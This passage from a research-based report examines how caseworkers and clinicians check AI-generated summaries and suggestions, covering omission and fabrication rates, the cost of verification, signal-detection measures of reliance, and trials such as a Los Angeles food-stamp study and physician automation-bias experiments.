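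Both tests support the conclusion that, among the best models of late 2026, the most accurate now rarely contradict the record, but all the models still often omit information. Not every leading model is that accurate. Muse Spark met more criteria than any other model in the table but also fabricated the most, at 1.68 material errors per task. An agency that chose it for its coverage would need to check its statements much more thoroughly.

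OpenAI's models had the lowest fabrication rates, but the model used to detect fabrications, GPT-6 Sol, is also OpenAI's and might miss mistakes that resemble its own. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because an OpenAI model also had the highest accuracy on MLCR-AA, where judges from three companies voted.

An agency that tells a model to avoid unsupported statements addresses the rarer problem and may make omissions, the more common one, worse, because the safest way to avoid a false statement is to say less. Dou and colleagues suggest having a model fill in a checklist first and then write the summary from it, though they have not tested this. For the warehouse worker, the checklist would be based on the law on leaving a job and would cover whether she told her employer about the danger and how the employer responded. If the model had to cite a source for each answer,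 or state that it had found nothing in the file, it would have had to look for the letters.

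## Why errors are hard to see in the finished text

The 50-word summary of the warehouse worker's file gives no sign that two letters are missing. Careless human work often contains a garbled sentence or an unfinished paragraph that alerts the reader, but a model's errors read as fluently as the rest of its text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies to patients as more readable and more empathetic than doctors' replies, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

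### Three meanings of "black box"

When people call AI a black box, they may mean that nobody can read a model's reasons off its computation. If a model writes that a claimant "resigned", the word results from billions of multiplications, and listing them wouldn't explain the choice. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not a reliable record of the computation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that the written reasoning can be unfaithful to the computation. It also points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users only a summary of that reasoning.

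The phrase can also refer to instructions and settings that the caseworker never sees. The software may have limited the answer to 50 words, given the model only ten of 55 pages, or required a date when the date was unknown. An agency could disclose all of this, since it or its supplier chose the settings.

The output may not show which passages in the case file it is based on. If a summary states that the claimant left mid-shift, for example, the caseworker can't tell whether this comes from the claimant's statement or the employer's letter, or has no basis in the file.

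The missing link to the source passages matters most for catching an error in a single case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that a faithful account of how a model reached its answer may help developers debug it, but does not seem to help people judge individual cases. Even a perfect record of the computation would only show the caseworker why the model wrote "resigned". A page number would be a faster way to find the evidence of whether the person did resign. Caseworkers may still miss errors when links are provided, because citations can raise trust even when the cited passage offers weak support, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier experiments.

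Hidden settings matter more for omissions. A caseworker who knows that the tool read only ten pages also knows that the summary can't cover the other 45, and can start by checking those.

### Looking up a statement and searching for a gap

Suppose a summary says the claimant received two warnings for lateness. With a page reference, a caseworker can check this in a minute. Without one, a true statement is still fairly quick to confirm, because the caseworker can stop searching once the warnings turn up. A fabricated statement takes longer, because the caseworker has to keep looking until satisfied that nothing in the file supports it. In both cases the caseworker knows what to look for, and a summary with eight statements needs at most eight searches.

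An omission leaves no text to point at. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why AI reviewers also miss omissions. Someone has to read the two letters about staffing to discover that the summary leaves them out. Nobody knows in advance which pages matter, so the caseworker has to reread the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

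In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much more a clinician may have to read to check a summary for omissions than for fabrications. They built software that marks possible errors in medical summaries for a clinician to review, and set it to keep the risk of missed errors below 15%. For fabrications, this was the chance that a summary contained any unsupported sentence the software had not marked. For omissions, it was the average share of missing facts that the software failed to show. On hospital discharge records averaging about 360 sentences, the software marked eight sentences of the summary as possible fabrications. To catch the omissions, it had to show the clinician 236 sentences of the original, or 66%. Across the three sets with the longest documents, the share was between 62% and 72%. A clinician who must read that much of the record saves little time. Better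 software could reduce these numbers, and the omission target came with a stricter statistical guarantee.

Some errors do show in the text itself. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial products for writing up medical consultations recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls. Anyone who knows the patient was on the phone can see that this is impossible. If a summary of a dismissal gives no reason for it, the gap is equally obvious.

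A passing mention can hide an omission, however. Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in a set of clinical notes and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A note can therefore lose the main statement of a fact and still refer to it elsewhere. If the warehouse summary left out the two letters but ended with "the manager said that staffing would not change", a reader might assume it had covered the subject. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice such omissions.

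### When a check is worth the time

A caseworker deciding whether to check an output faces a trade-off that a simple model can describe. Let p be the chance that the output contains a serious error, L the cost of letting the error through and c the cost of checking. If a check always found the error, it would be worth making whenever p × L was greater than c. Real checks miss things, so the model also needs d, the chance that the check finds the error. The check is worth making when

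p × d × L > c

Suppose that 10% of outputs contain a serious error, and that each error missed eventually leads to a loss equivalent to 600 minutes, counting the appeal, the rework and the harm to the claimant. A check that takes 20 minutes and finds half the errors then saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 minutes on average, which is more than the 20 minutes it takes. These numbers are invented, though clinicians in an experiment described below also found about half the errors. The table changes one assumption at a time.

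| Situation | Expected saving (minutes) | Cost of check (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of outputs have an error | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The error rate falls to 6% | 18 | 20 | No |
| A time target doubles the cost of each minute | 30 | 40 | No |
| The file is three times as long | 30 | 60 | No |

A time target makes checking harder to justify because each minute spent on one file makes another late. Longer files take longer to reread. They also tend to produce more errors, which is a reason to check them, but in this example a 60-minute check would be worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 20%.

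In the second row, more errors reach the decision even though the model has improved. With the weaker model, the caseworker checks the output and catches half the errors, so 5% of outputs still contain one. With the better model, the caseworker stops checking, and 6% do. The total of checking time and expected losses still falls from 50 minutes per file (20 for the check and 30 in expected losses) to 36, so the change isn't necessarily a mistake.

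Skipping the check becomes a mistake if the caseworker's figure for the loss from an error (L) leaves out most of the harm. The claimant loses the benefit and an appeal body does much of the rework, so perhaps 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the caseworker. A caseworker who counted only those 60 minutes would not check unless the model was wrong in more than two-thirds of cases. Most caseworkers presumably care about claimants, and quality reviews give them another reason to check, but they face a time target every day, while an appeal may come months later or never.

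The chance of finding an error may also fall as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and concludes that highly accurate output can cost more to verify. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's calculation that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI system gets more accurate. In the example, if d fell to 25% as the error rate dropped to 6%, the expected saving would be only nine minutes.

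Caseworkers also have to guess p, and their experience with one task may mislead them about another. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested models on workflows for regulated firms. One open-weight model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time when reconciling a statement. It was about as accurate as a coin toss at judging whether the figures matched, and it gave the correct discrepancy far less often. A user who trusted it because of the other workflows would have checked its reconciliations too little.

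A reviewer short of time can check only the most doubtful statements, starting with the least certain if the tool reports its confidence in each. Without such ratings, according to *The Checking Problem*, the reviewer has nothing to sort the statements by. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested partial checks with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts with planted errors. With a single lookup, the reviewer picked the faulty line, and so caught the error, 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. It made about 1.5 fewer lookups each time the error rate it was given halved. At a rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30, and the reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews. These results show only that one AI system roughly follows a model that weighs checking time against the time errors are expected to waste. Partial checks also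 do little to catch omissions, because a missing fact has no line to look up.

### How many errors people find

Researchers can directly measure how well people check a text by planting errors in it and counting how many they catch. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that did this with AI-drafted replies to patients. The reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors, meaning statements that were plainly wrong.

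This is surprising if omissions are much harder to find. One possible explanation is that a reviewer who edits a draft without checking the patient's record will miss both kinds of error, even though false statements are easier to look up. The study also looked at short messages, and the gap between the two kinds of error could be wider for a summary of a long file, where searching for an omission takes much longer.

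Clinicians who had the source in front of them did better. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians highlighted important content missing from summaries and then edited the summaries. In 38 reviews without help from the software, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. The model had made these omissions itself, rather than researchers planting them, and GPT-5 had identified them by comparing each source with its summary. Two clinicians who labelled some of the same material did not fully agree on what counted as an omission, so some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion.

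Fox and colleagues call 50.4% an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians were asked to look for missing content, a stronger prompt than most caseworkers get. The documents were also short, from collections that average 52 and 115 sentences per document. At the same pace, checking a file of several thousand sentences would take hours.

Highlighting an error does not guarantee that someone corrects it. In the 37 reviews where the software highlighted likely errors, clinicians edited fabricated sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had highlighted them.

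Fox and colleagues collected two other results that show how much error detection depends on the task. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of omissions that could be detected from the report's wording alone, such as a missing word, but individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%. Two physicians reviewed clinical texts that each contained either one wrong statement or none, and correctly judged whether there was an error 81% and 69% of the time. Agencies that rely on one reviewer per case should expect similar variation between caseworkers.

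Records of live use show how people handle drafts, but not how many errors they miss, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and time savings were inconsistent. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

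A high editing rate doesn't prove that staff are checking for errors, because a clinician can shorten a reply and make it friendlier but leave the wrong dose in place. Low use of the drafts also fits the cost model, since people can always do the work without the tool. Writing a two-line reply to a patient may be quicker than checking a draft, but summarizing a 300-page file is rarely quicker than checking a summary, so caseworkers are more likely to have to choose between a long check and none.

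### Why a model's reasons may not help

In early experiments, having the model explain its answer often made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations written by human experts helped no more than the AI's own. It suggested that a system designed to produce the most convincing explanation may be poorly suited to helping people catch its mistakes.

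Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, traced over-reliance to the effort of checking the AI's answers. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions, the AI also explained its answer, for example by highlighting a path through the maze. On easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people followed wrong answers, because solving the maze took about as little effort as checking the path. On hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they helped more when they were easier to follow. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. These results are what we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right.

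Fok and Weld generalized this, claiming that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They reviewed 29 published comparisons to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let people check the answer. In 21 of the other 24, it did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the unhelpful explanations listed the factors that had influenced the AI, such as the words in a review that made it look fake. These results strongly support the claim, though five successes is a small number, and Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results they could already see.

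One successful kind of task was answering factual questions from a trusted text, with the relevant passage beside the answer. This resembles a caseworker checking one statement in a summary. But Fok and Weld also point out that some explanations let people verify only one kind of answer. A highlighted path to the exit proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a quoted page can prove that the employer gave a warning, but no single page can prove that a summary is complete.

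*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the claim that explanations must be verifiable. It agrees that studies have found little evidence that explanations improve decisions, but argues that an explanation can help without revealing whether the answer is right, by steering people towards what they already know. For example, an agency might tell caseworkers that its tool gets the end date of employment wrong in a third of files with handwritten evidence. This warning doesn't verify any particular date, but it gives a caseworker who spoke to the claimant last week a good reason to trust the call notes over the summary. In the cost model, a page reference reduces the effort of checking, and a warning like this gives a better estimate of p. An agency can provide both, which makes the dispute less important in practice.

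Palod and colleagues tested what happens when people have an explanation but no way to check it. High school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
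|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The safest reading of Palod and colleagues' figures is that people accepted roughly half the wrong answers whatever explanation they saw. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, since people accepted wrong answers about as often with it as with no explanation. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by seven. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point drop could be chance.

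Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, against 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it showed nothing about how the first model had worked. A caseworker's feeling of understanding the model is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

An earlier experiment partly supports showing both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to judge questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Checking can therefore entrench an error if the reader is looking for confirmation.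 A caseworker who opens the warehouse file to confirm that the claimant walked out will find that claim on one page and may stop before reaching her letters.

Asking the model for the best evidence on each side could help with that file. If the model had the letters but left them out of a 50-word summary as too minor, the request could lead it to include them. But if the retrieval step never gave the model the letters, it would present her side without them, and the result would look just as balanced.

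## How professionals respond to wrong suggestions

Caseworkers often encounter a model's errors while answering a client's question, when they have a minute or so to decide whether to use the suggested answer. A trial in Los Angeles measured how well caseworkers make that decision, and several studies have tested physicians in a similar situation.

### The Los Angeles food-stamp trial

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits that help people apply for food stamps. They averaged about four years of experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme, and the researchers asked them not to use Google, a chatbot or any other tool. The questions came from a set of 770 that the researchers built around mistakes that often appear in the programme's quality-control data, such as misapplied deductions.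 GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two food-stamp auditors confirmed each answer.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a suggestion with every question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had chosen them in advance so that they could set how often each caseworker's chatbot was right, from 53% of the time (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%. The suggestions were worded using real answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each question, the researchers picked the most helpful right answer and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. Because the researchers controlled the accuracy, the results remain useful now that models are better than they were in 2025.

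Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 20–25%. The table shows how the others did.

| Chatbot | Average accuracy of its suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| Low quality (53–73%) | 63% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 87% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 |
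| High quality (96–100%) | 98% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 |

Even the low-quality chatbots helped on average. But every group would have scored higher by accepting all the suggestions, and the shortfall grew from 6 points with the low-quality chatbots to about 22 with the best ones. Caseworkers' accuracy levelled off once the chatbots were about 80% accurate, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Nava's real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers is close to that level, having answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. The plateau was most pronounced on the harder questions. When the suggestions were always right, caseworkers got 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% on their own, but they still turned down a correct answer about a third of the time.

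The researchers attributed the plateau to a lack of trust. Caseworkers estimated that 76% of the suggestions they saw were right, while the true average was 86%. Their estimates were also almost unrelated to the actual accuracy of the chatbot they used, with a correlation of 0.04. More than half of them saw chatbots whose accuracy differed by only a few points, which would lower the correlation in any case. But others saw a chatbot that was wrong on nearly half the questions, and their ratings barely reflected it.

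Caseworkers who thought highly of their chatbot scored better, but this does not necessarily show good judgement. Even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than a caseworker working alone, so caseworkers who followed the suggestions more often tended to score higher. Experience made little difference to scores. The suggestions saved almost no time, as a typical answer took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 seconds without.

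### When wrong suggestions outweigh right ones

Gosciak and colleagues examined the effect of a single wrong suggestion using the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for some caseworkers, a right one for others and none for the rest. These questions were harder than average. The last column of the table shows the break-even point, the accuracy above which a chatbot helps on average.

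| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where it fell from 75% to 30%. Many caseworkers who would have been right on their own answered incorrectly after seeing a wrong suggestion.

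The break-even points follow from the other three columns. Let a₀ be caseworkers' accuracy without a suggestion, aᵣ their accuracy with a right one and a_w their accuracy with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right with probability p, caseworkers who use it are right on average

p × aᵣ + (1 − p) × a_w

of the time. Setting this equal to a₀ and solving for p gives

p = (a₀ − a_w) ÷ (aᵣ − a_w)

For all 35 questions, p is (38.0 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. A chatbot could be wrong most of the time without doing harm on average because caseworkers missed most of these questions without its help, which left few right answers for a wrong suggestion to change. On the easy questions, caseworkers had many more right answers to lose and fewer to gain, so the chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time.

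A chatbot that was right 85% of the time on every kind of question would raise accuracy by about 37 points on the hard questions and 2 points on the easy ones. Nava's chatbot did worse when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, getting 76% right. At that level, it would lower accuracy on the easy questions by about 3 points. An agency could reasonably offer suggestions only on topics its staff find difficult.

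These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- Caseworkers react to a right or wrong suggestion in the same way however often the chatbot errs. The trial gives this some support, because agreement with the suggestions did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.
- The chatbot's errors are spread evenly over the questions in each row. In practice, a chatbot may go wrong mostly on the questions that people also find hard, where its errors do less harm.
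- Every mistake costs the same. If an agency counted each mistake the chatbot causes as twice as bad as one it prevents, the overall break-even point would rise from 36% to 53%.

The figure of 81% is the least reliable, because only four questions were easy. The researchers also classified questions by how well the unaided group had done on them, so some probably counted as easy only because that group guessed well. If so, true unaided accuracy is below 75%, and the break-even point is lower too. Three questions that every participant answered avoid this problem, because the researchers chose them beforehand. Accuracy on those was 58.1% without a suggestion, 81.7% with a right one and 24.7% with a wrong one, which gives a break-even point of 59%.

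By the same figures, caseworkers who answer 100 questions like the 35 with a chatbot that is right on 85 of them would reject about 23 of the right suggestions. On the 15 questions with wrong suggestions, they would make about three more mistakes than they would have made alone. Gosciak and colleagues therefore consider under-reliance, the failure to use right answers, a much larger problem than over-reliance. That is a fair reading of the totals, but the three clients affected by the extra mistakes would have received correct advice without the tool.

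Four questions in the trial were closer to casework than the rest because the answer depended on a combination of facts about the client. For example, the answer to the question about travel to a medical appointment depended on age and disability. On these four questions, caseworkers were right 33% of the time without a suggestion, 68% with a right suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. Four questions are too few to generalise from, but it is plausible that people are easier to mislead when they have to combine facts.

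### Telling right from wrong, and the habit of agreeing

A caseworker can accept too many wrong suggestions because she can't tell them from right ones, or because she tends to agree with whatever the tool proposes. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI output, treating an error that the person corrects as a hit and a correct statement that the person changes as a false alarm. For suggestions, let H be the share of wrong ones a caseworker rejects and F the share of right ones she rejects. Then

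d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The quantity d′ measures the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and it is 0 for someone who rejects both kinds equally often. The quantity c measures the general tendency to accept or reject suggestions, and it is positive for people who lean towards accepting them and negative for people who lean towards rejecting them.

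Two hypothetical caseworkers, Ana and Ben, are equally good at telling wrong suggestions from right ones (both have a d′ of 1), but Ben rejects more readily. Ana rejects 50% of wrong suggestions and 16% of right ones, while Ben rejects 84% and 50%. Their thresholds for rejection, c, are 0.5 and −0.5. Out of 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, Ana accepts five wrong ones and rejects about 14 right ones, while Ben accepts one or two wrong ones and rejects 45 right ones. Training staff to be sceptical could move Ana to Ben's threshold without making her any better at spotting errors. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and treats reflexive suspicion as the opposite fault.

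In the food-stamp trial, caseworkers rejected 27% of the right suggestions on the 35 questions. The share of wrong suggestions they rejected (H) is less clear. When the suggestion was wrong, they answered correctly 18.5% of the time, but they may have rejected other wrong suggestions and then picked a different wrong option. If half of their rejections led to the right answer, H would be 37% and d′, which measures how well they told wrong suggestions from right ones, would be about 0.3, which is weak. If all of them did, d′ would be slightly negative. The accuracy figures alone can't show how well caseworkers spotted wrong suggestions, but other results suggest that they agreed out of habit. They agreed with good and bad chatbots at similar rates, and those who had agreed more often on earlier questions were more likely to agree on the next one. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement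 depended mainly on each person's general tendency to agree.

People sometimes favour their own judgement over the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI's advice contradicted the person's judgement in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and strongly preferred their own first answer. Using their own signal detection model, Berger and colleagues likewise attribute people's errors to both poor discrimination and too little reliance on the AI.

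One likely reason for the difference is knowledge. A caseworker facing an unfamiliar rule may have no view to defend, unlike someone who has already formed one. Timing may matter too. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making up their own minds. The food-stamp caseworkers saw the suggestion together with the question.

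### Physicians given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

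Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Those given the flawed set also named the correct diagnosis first less often (76.1% versus 90.5%). Only half of their cases contained an error, so if the errors did no harm on the other cases, the 14-point difference implies a loss of about 28 points on the affected ones.

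In the trial, flawed recommendations still affected physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also can't show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone, because no group worked without the model.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other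 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic-light rating for each case together, so the trial can't separate their effects. In signal detection terms, a general accuracy figure mostly shifts people's tendency to agree, whereas a rating for each case can also help them tell right from wrong, so the traffic light seems more promising. It may work less well on ordinary errors, though, because the researchers had inserted the mistakes on purpose and three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When several models misread a document in the same way, they could rate the mistake green.

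Unaltered AI advice can help professionals, although faulty advice is harder for them to handle. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with records from 107 patients. Using an AI system reduced the share of cardiologists' assessments with clinically significant errors from 24.3% to 13.1%, and the share with missing content from 37.4% to 17.8%.

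### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Gosciak and colleagues propose adding word-for-word citations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check a suggestion, but their trial didn't include any. A study from August 2026 shows how citations might help or mislead.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from a system built on the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could change their original choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

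The table shows how often physicians who had been wrong switched to the system's right answer, and how often physicians who had been right kept their answer when the system was wrong. d′ and c are calculated from these two rates, and the ten datasets are included for comparison.

| | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues' ten datasets | 34% | 80% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
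| Chanda and colleagues, all answers | 64.3% | 64.6% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| At least one citation seemed to support the answer | 76.9% | 34.8% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| No citation seemed to support it | 34.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 | −0.9 |

On average, the physicians favored neither accepting nor rejecting advice, but their responses differed greatly depending on whether the advice appeared to have support. When it did not, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice and two-thirds of the right advice. When it did, they accepted most of both.

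Trusting an answer that seems well supported is a sensible rule. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in a citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. The rule fails when a source covers the right subject, such as the right disease and drug, but lacks the fact that makes the answer correct. In the warehouse worker's file, the employer's letter about the night she left could similarly seem to support "resigned without good cause", although it can't show whether she had complained about safety.

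The figure for how often physicians resisted wrong advice that a citation seemed to support comes from only 23 decisions, and in 15 of them the physician gave up a right answer. Physicians judged for themselves whether a citation was supportive, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign physicians to see different citations or none, and part of the overall gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with citations that support them, contradict them or only share their subject.

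### Earlier research

Researchers studied over-reliance on simpler automated systems, and then in the reading of medical images, long before generative models were common. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and diagnosis, describes experiments in which people read mammograms and other scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Yet when a large Swedish trial introduced AI into routine breast screening, cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and the workload of reading scans fell by 44%. An agency needs both kinds of figures, because the experiments measure accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong, while the trial measures the effect over all cases, most of which the AI presumably got right.

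More training in the subject may offer some protection. In a small simulation of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that radiologists at a higher level of training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The cases were written descriptions rather than images, and the researchers caution that the effect needs to be confirmed in larger groups. Explanations from the AI seem to help less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older study in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and to 63.9% when the model also explained them. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

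Good advice from a generative model sometimes does little to improve professionals' decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference, although the model alone scored 92%, as Sánchez reports. This resembles the food-stamp plateau, except that the physicians gained almost nothing.

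The result fits a wider pattern. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. According to Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the combination did slightly worse on average than whichever was better on its own, especially on decision tasks. The combination can still do better than people alone, as it did in the food-stamp trial, where caseworkers with a chatbot did better than unaided caseworkers but worse than the chatbot alone in every quality band. Whether an agency should call that a success depends on whether it could ever let the chatbot answer by itself.

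Research on civil servants describes selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype of the person concerned. This would be a serious fault in a benefits office, because the average rate of agreement could seem acceptable while the errors fell on one group. The food-stamp trial is only a weak test of this. Its researchers changed the imaginary client's age or gender on most questions, in ways that didn't affect the correct answer, and found no significant effect on accuracy with or without suggestions. But they didn't vary ethnicity, and a quiz about rules leaves less room for stereotypes than a judgement about whether a claimant is telling the truth.

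### How far the food-stamp results carry over

The trial tested knowledge of rules. Its background panel listed five facts about the client, and there was no file to search, so the results are weak evidence of whether a caseworker would notice that a summary had left out a letter. Controlled trials that use whole files are closer to the task of checking a summary.

The multiple-choice format could have made wrong suggestions easier to reject, because a list of options can remind a caseworker of the right answer. But the ban on outside tools made suggestions harder to check. About 65% of participants normally used Google at least once a day, and in real work they could also have asked a colleague. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers they could find, so the errors were probably more convincing than a typical chatbot mistake of the time. Participants said only about half the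 questions resembled their day-to-day work.

Halfway through, 37% of participants failed an attention check that told them to select a particular answer. Some of the rejected right suggestions may reflect careless clicking rather than distrust. But excluding the participants who failed hardly changes the main result. Among those who passed, accuracy on the 35 questions was 39% without a suggestion, 73% with a right one and 21% with a wrong one. Gosciak and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted in real life too.

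The test took about half an hour, at under 40 seconds a question. Over months, caseworkers might learn where a tool is unreliable, or they might stop checking it. They might also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths during colonoscopy fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely, though a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

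### Fourteen weeks with the real chatbot

The same project also tested Nava's chatbot in everyday work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Some of the evaluators work for Nava. Unlike the simulated suggestions, the real chatbot linked its answers to sources and could reply that it had no answer.

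About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot, entering 14 prompts each on average, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that handled many quick enquiries than at those that worked with the same clients for a long period. The heaviest users were at sites where staff took part in training and managers kept encouraging them. When asked whether they would recommend the chatbot to colleagues, 40% were enthusiastic. The evaluation reports a net score of 11 (the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics), so about 29% were critics.

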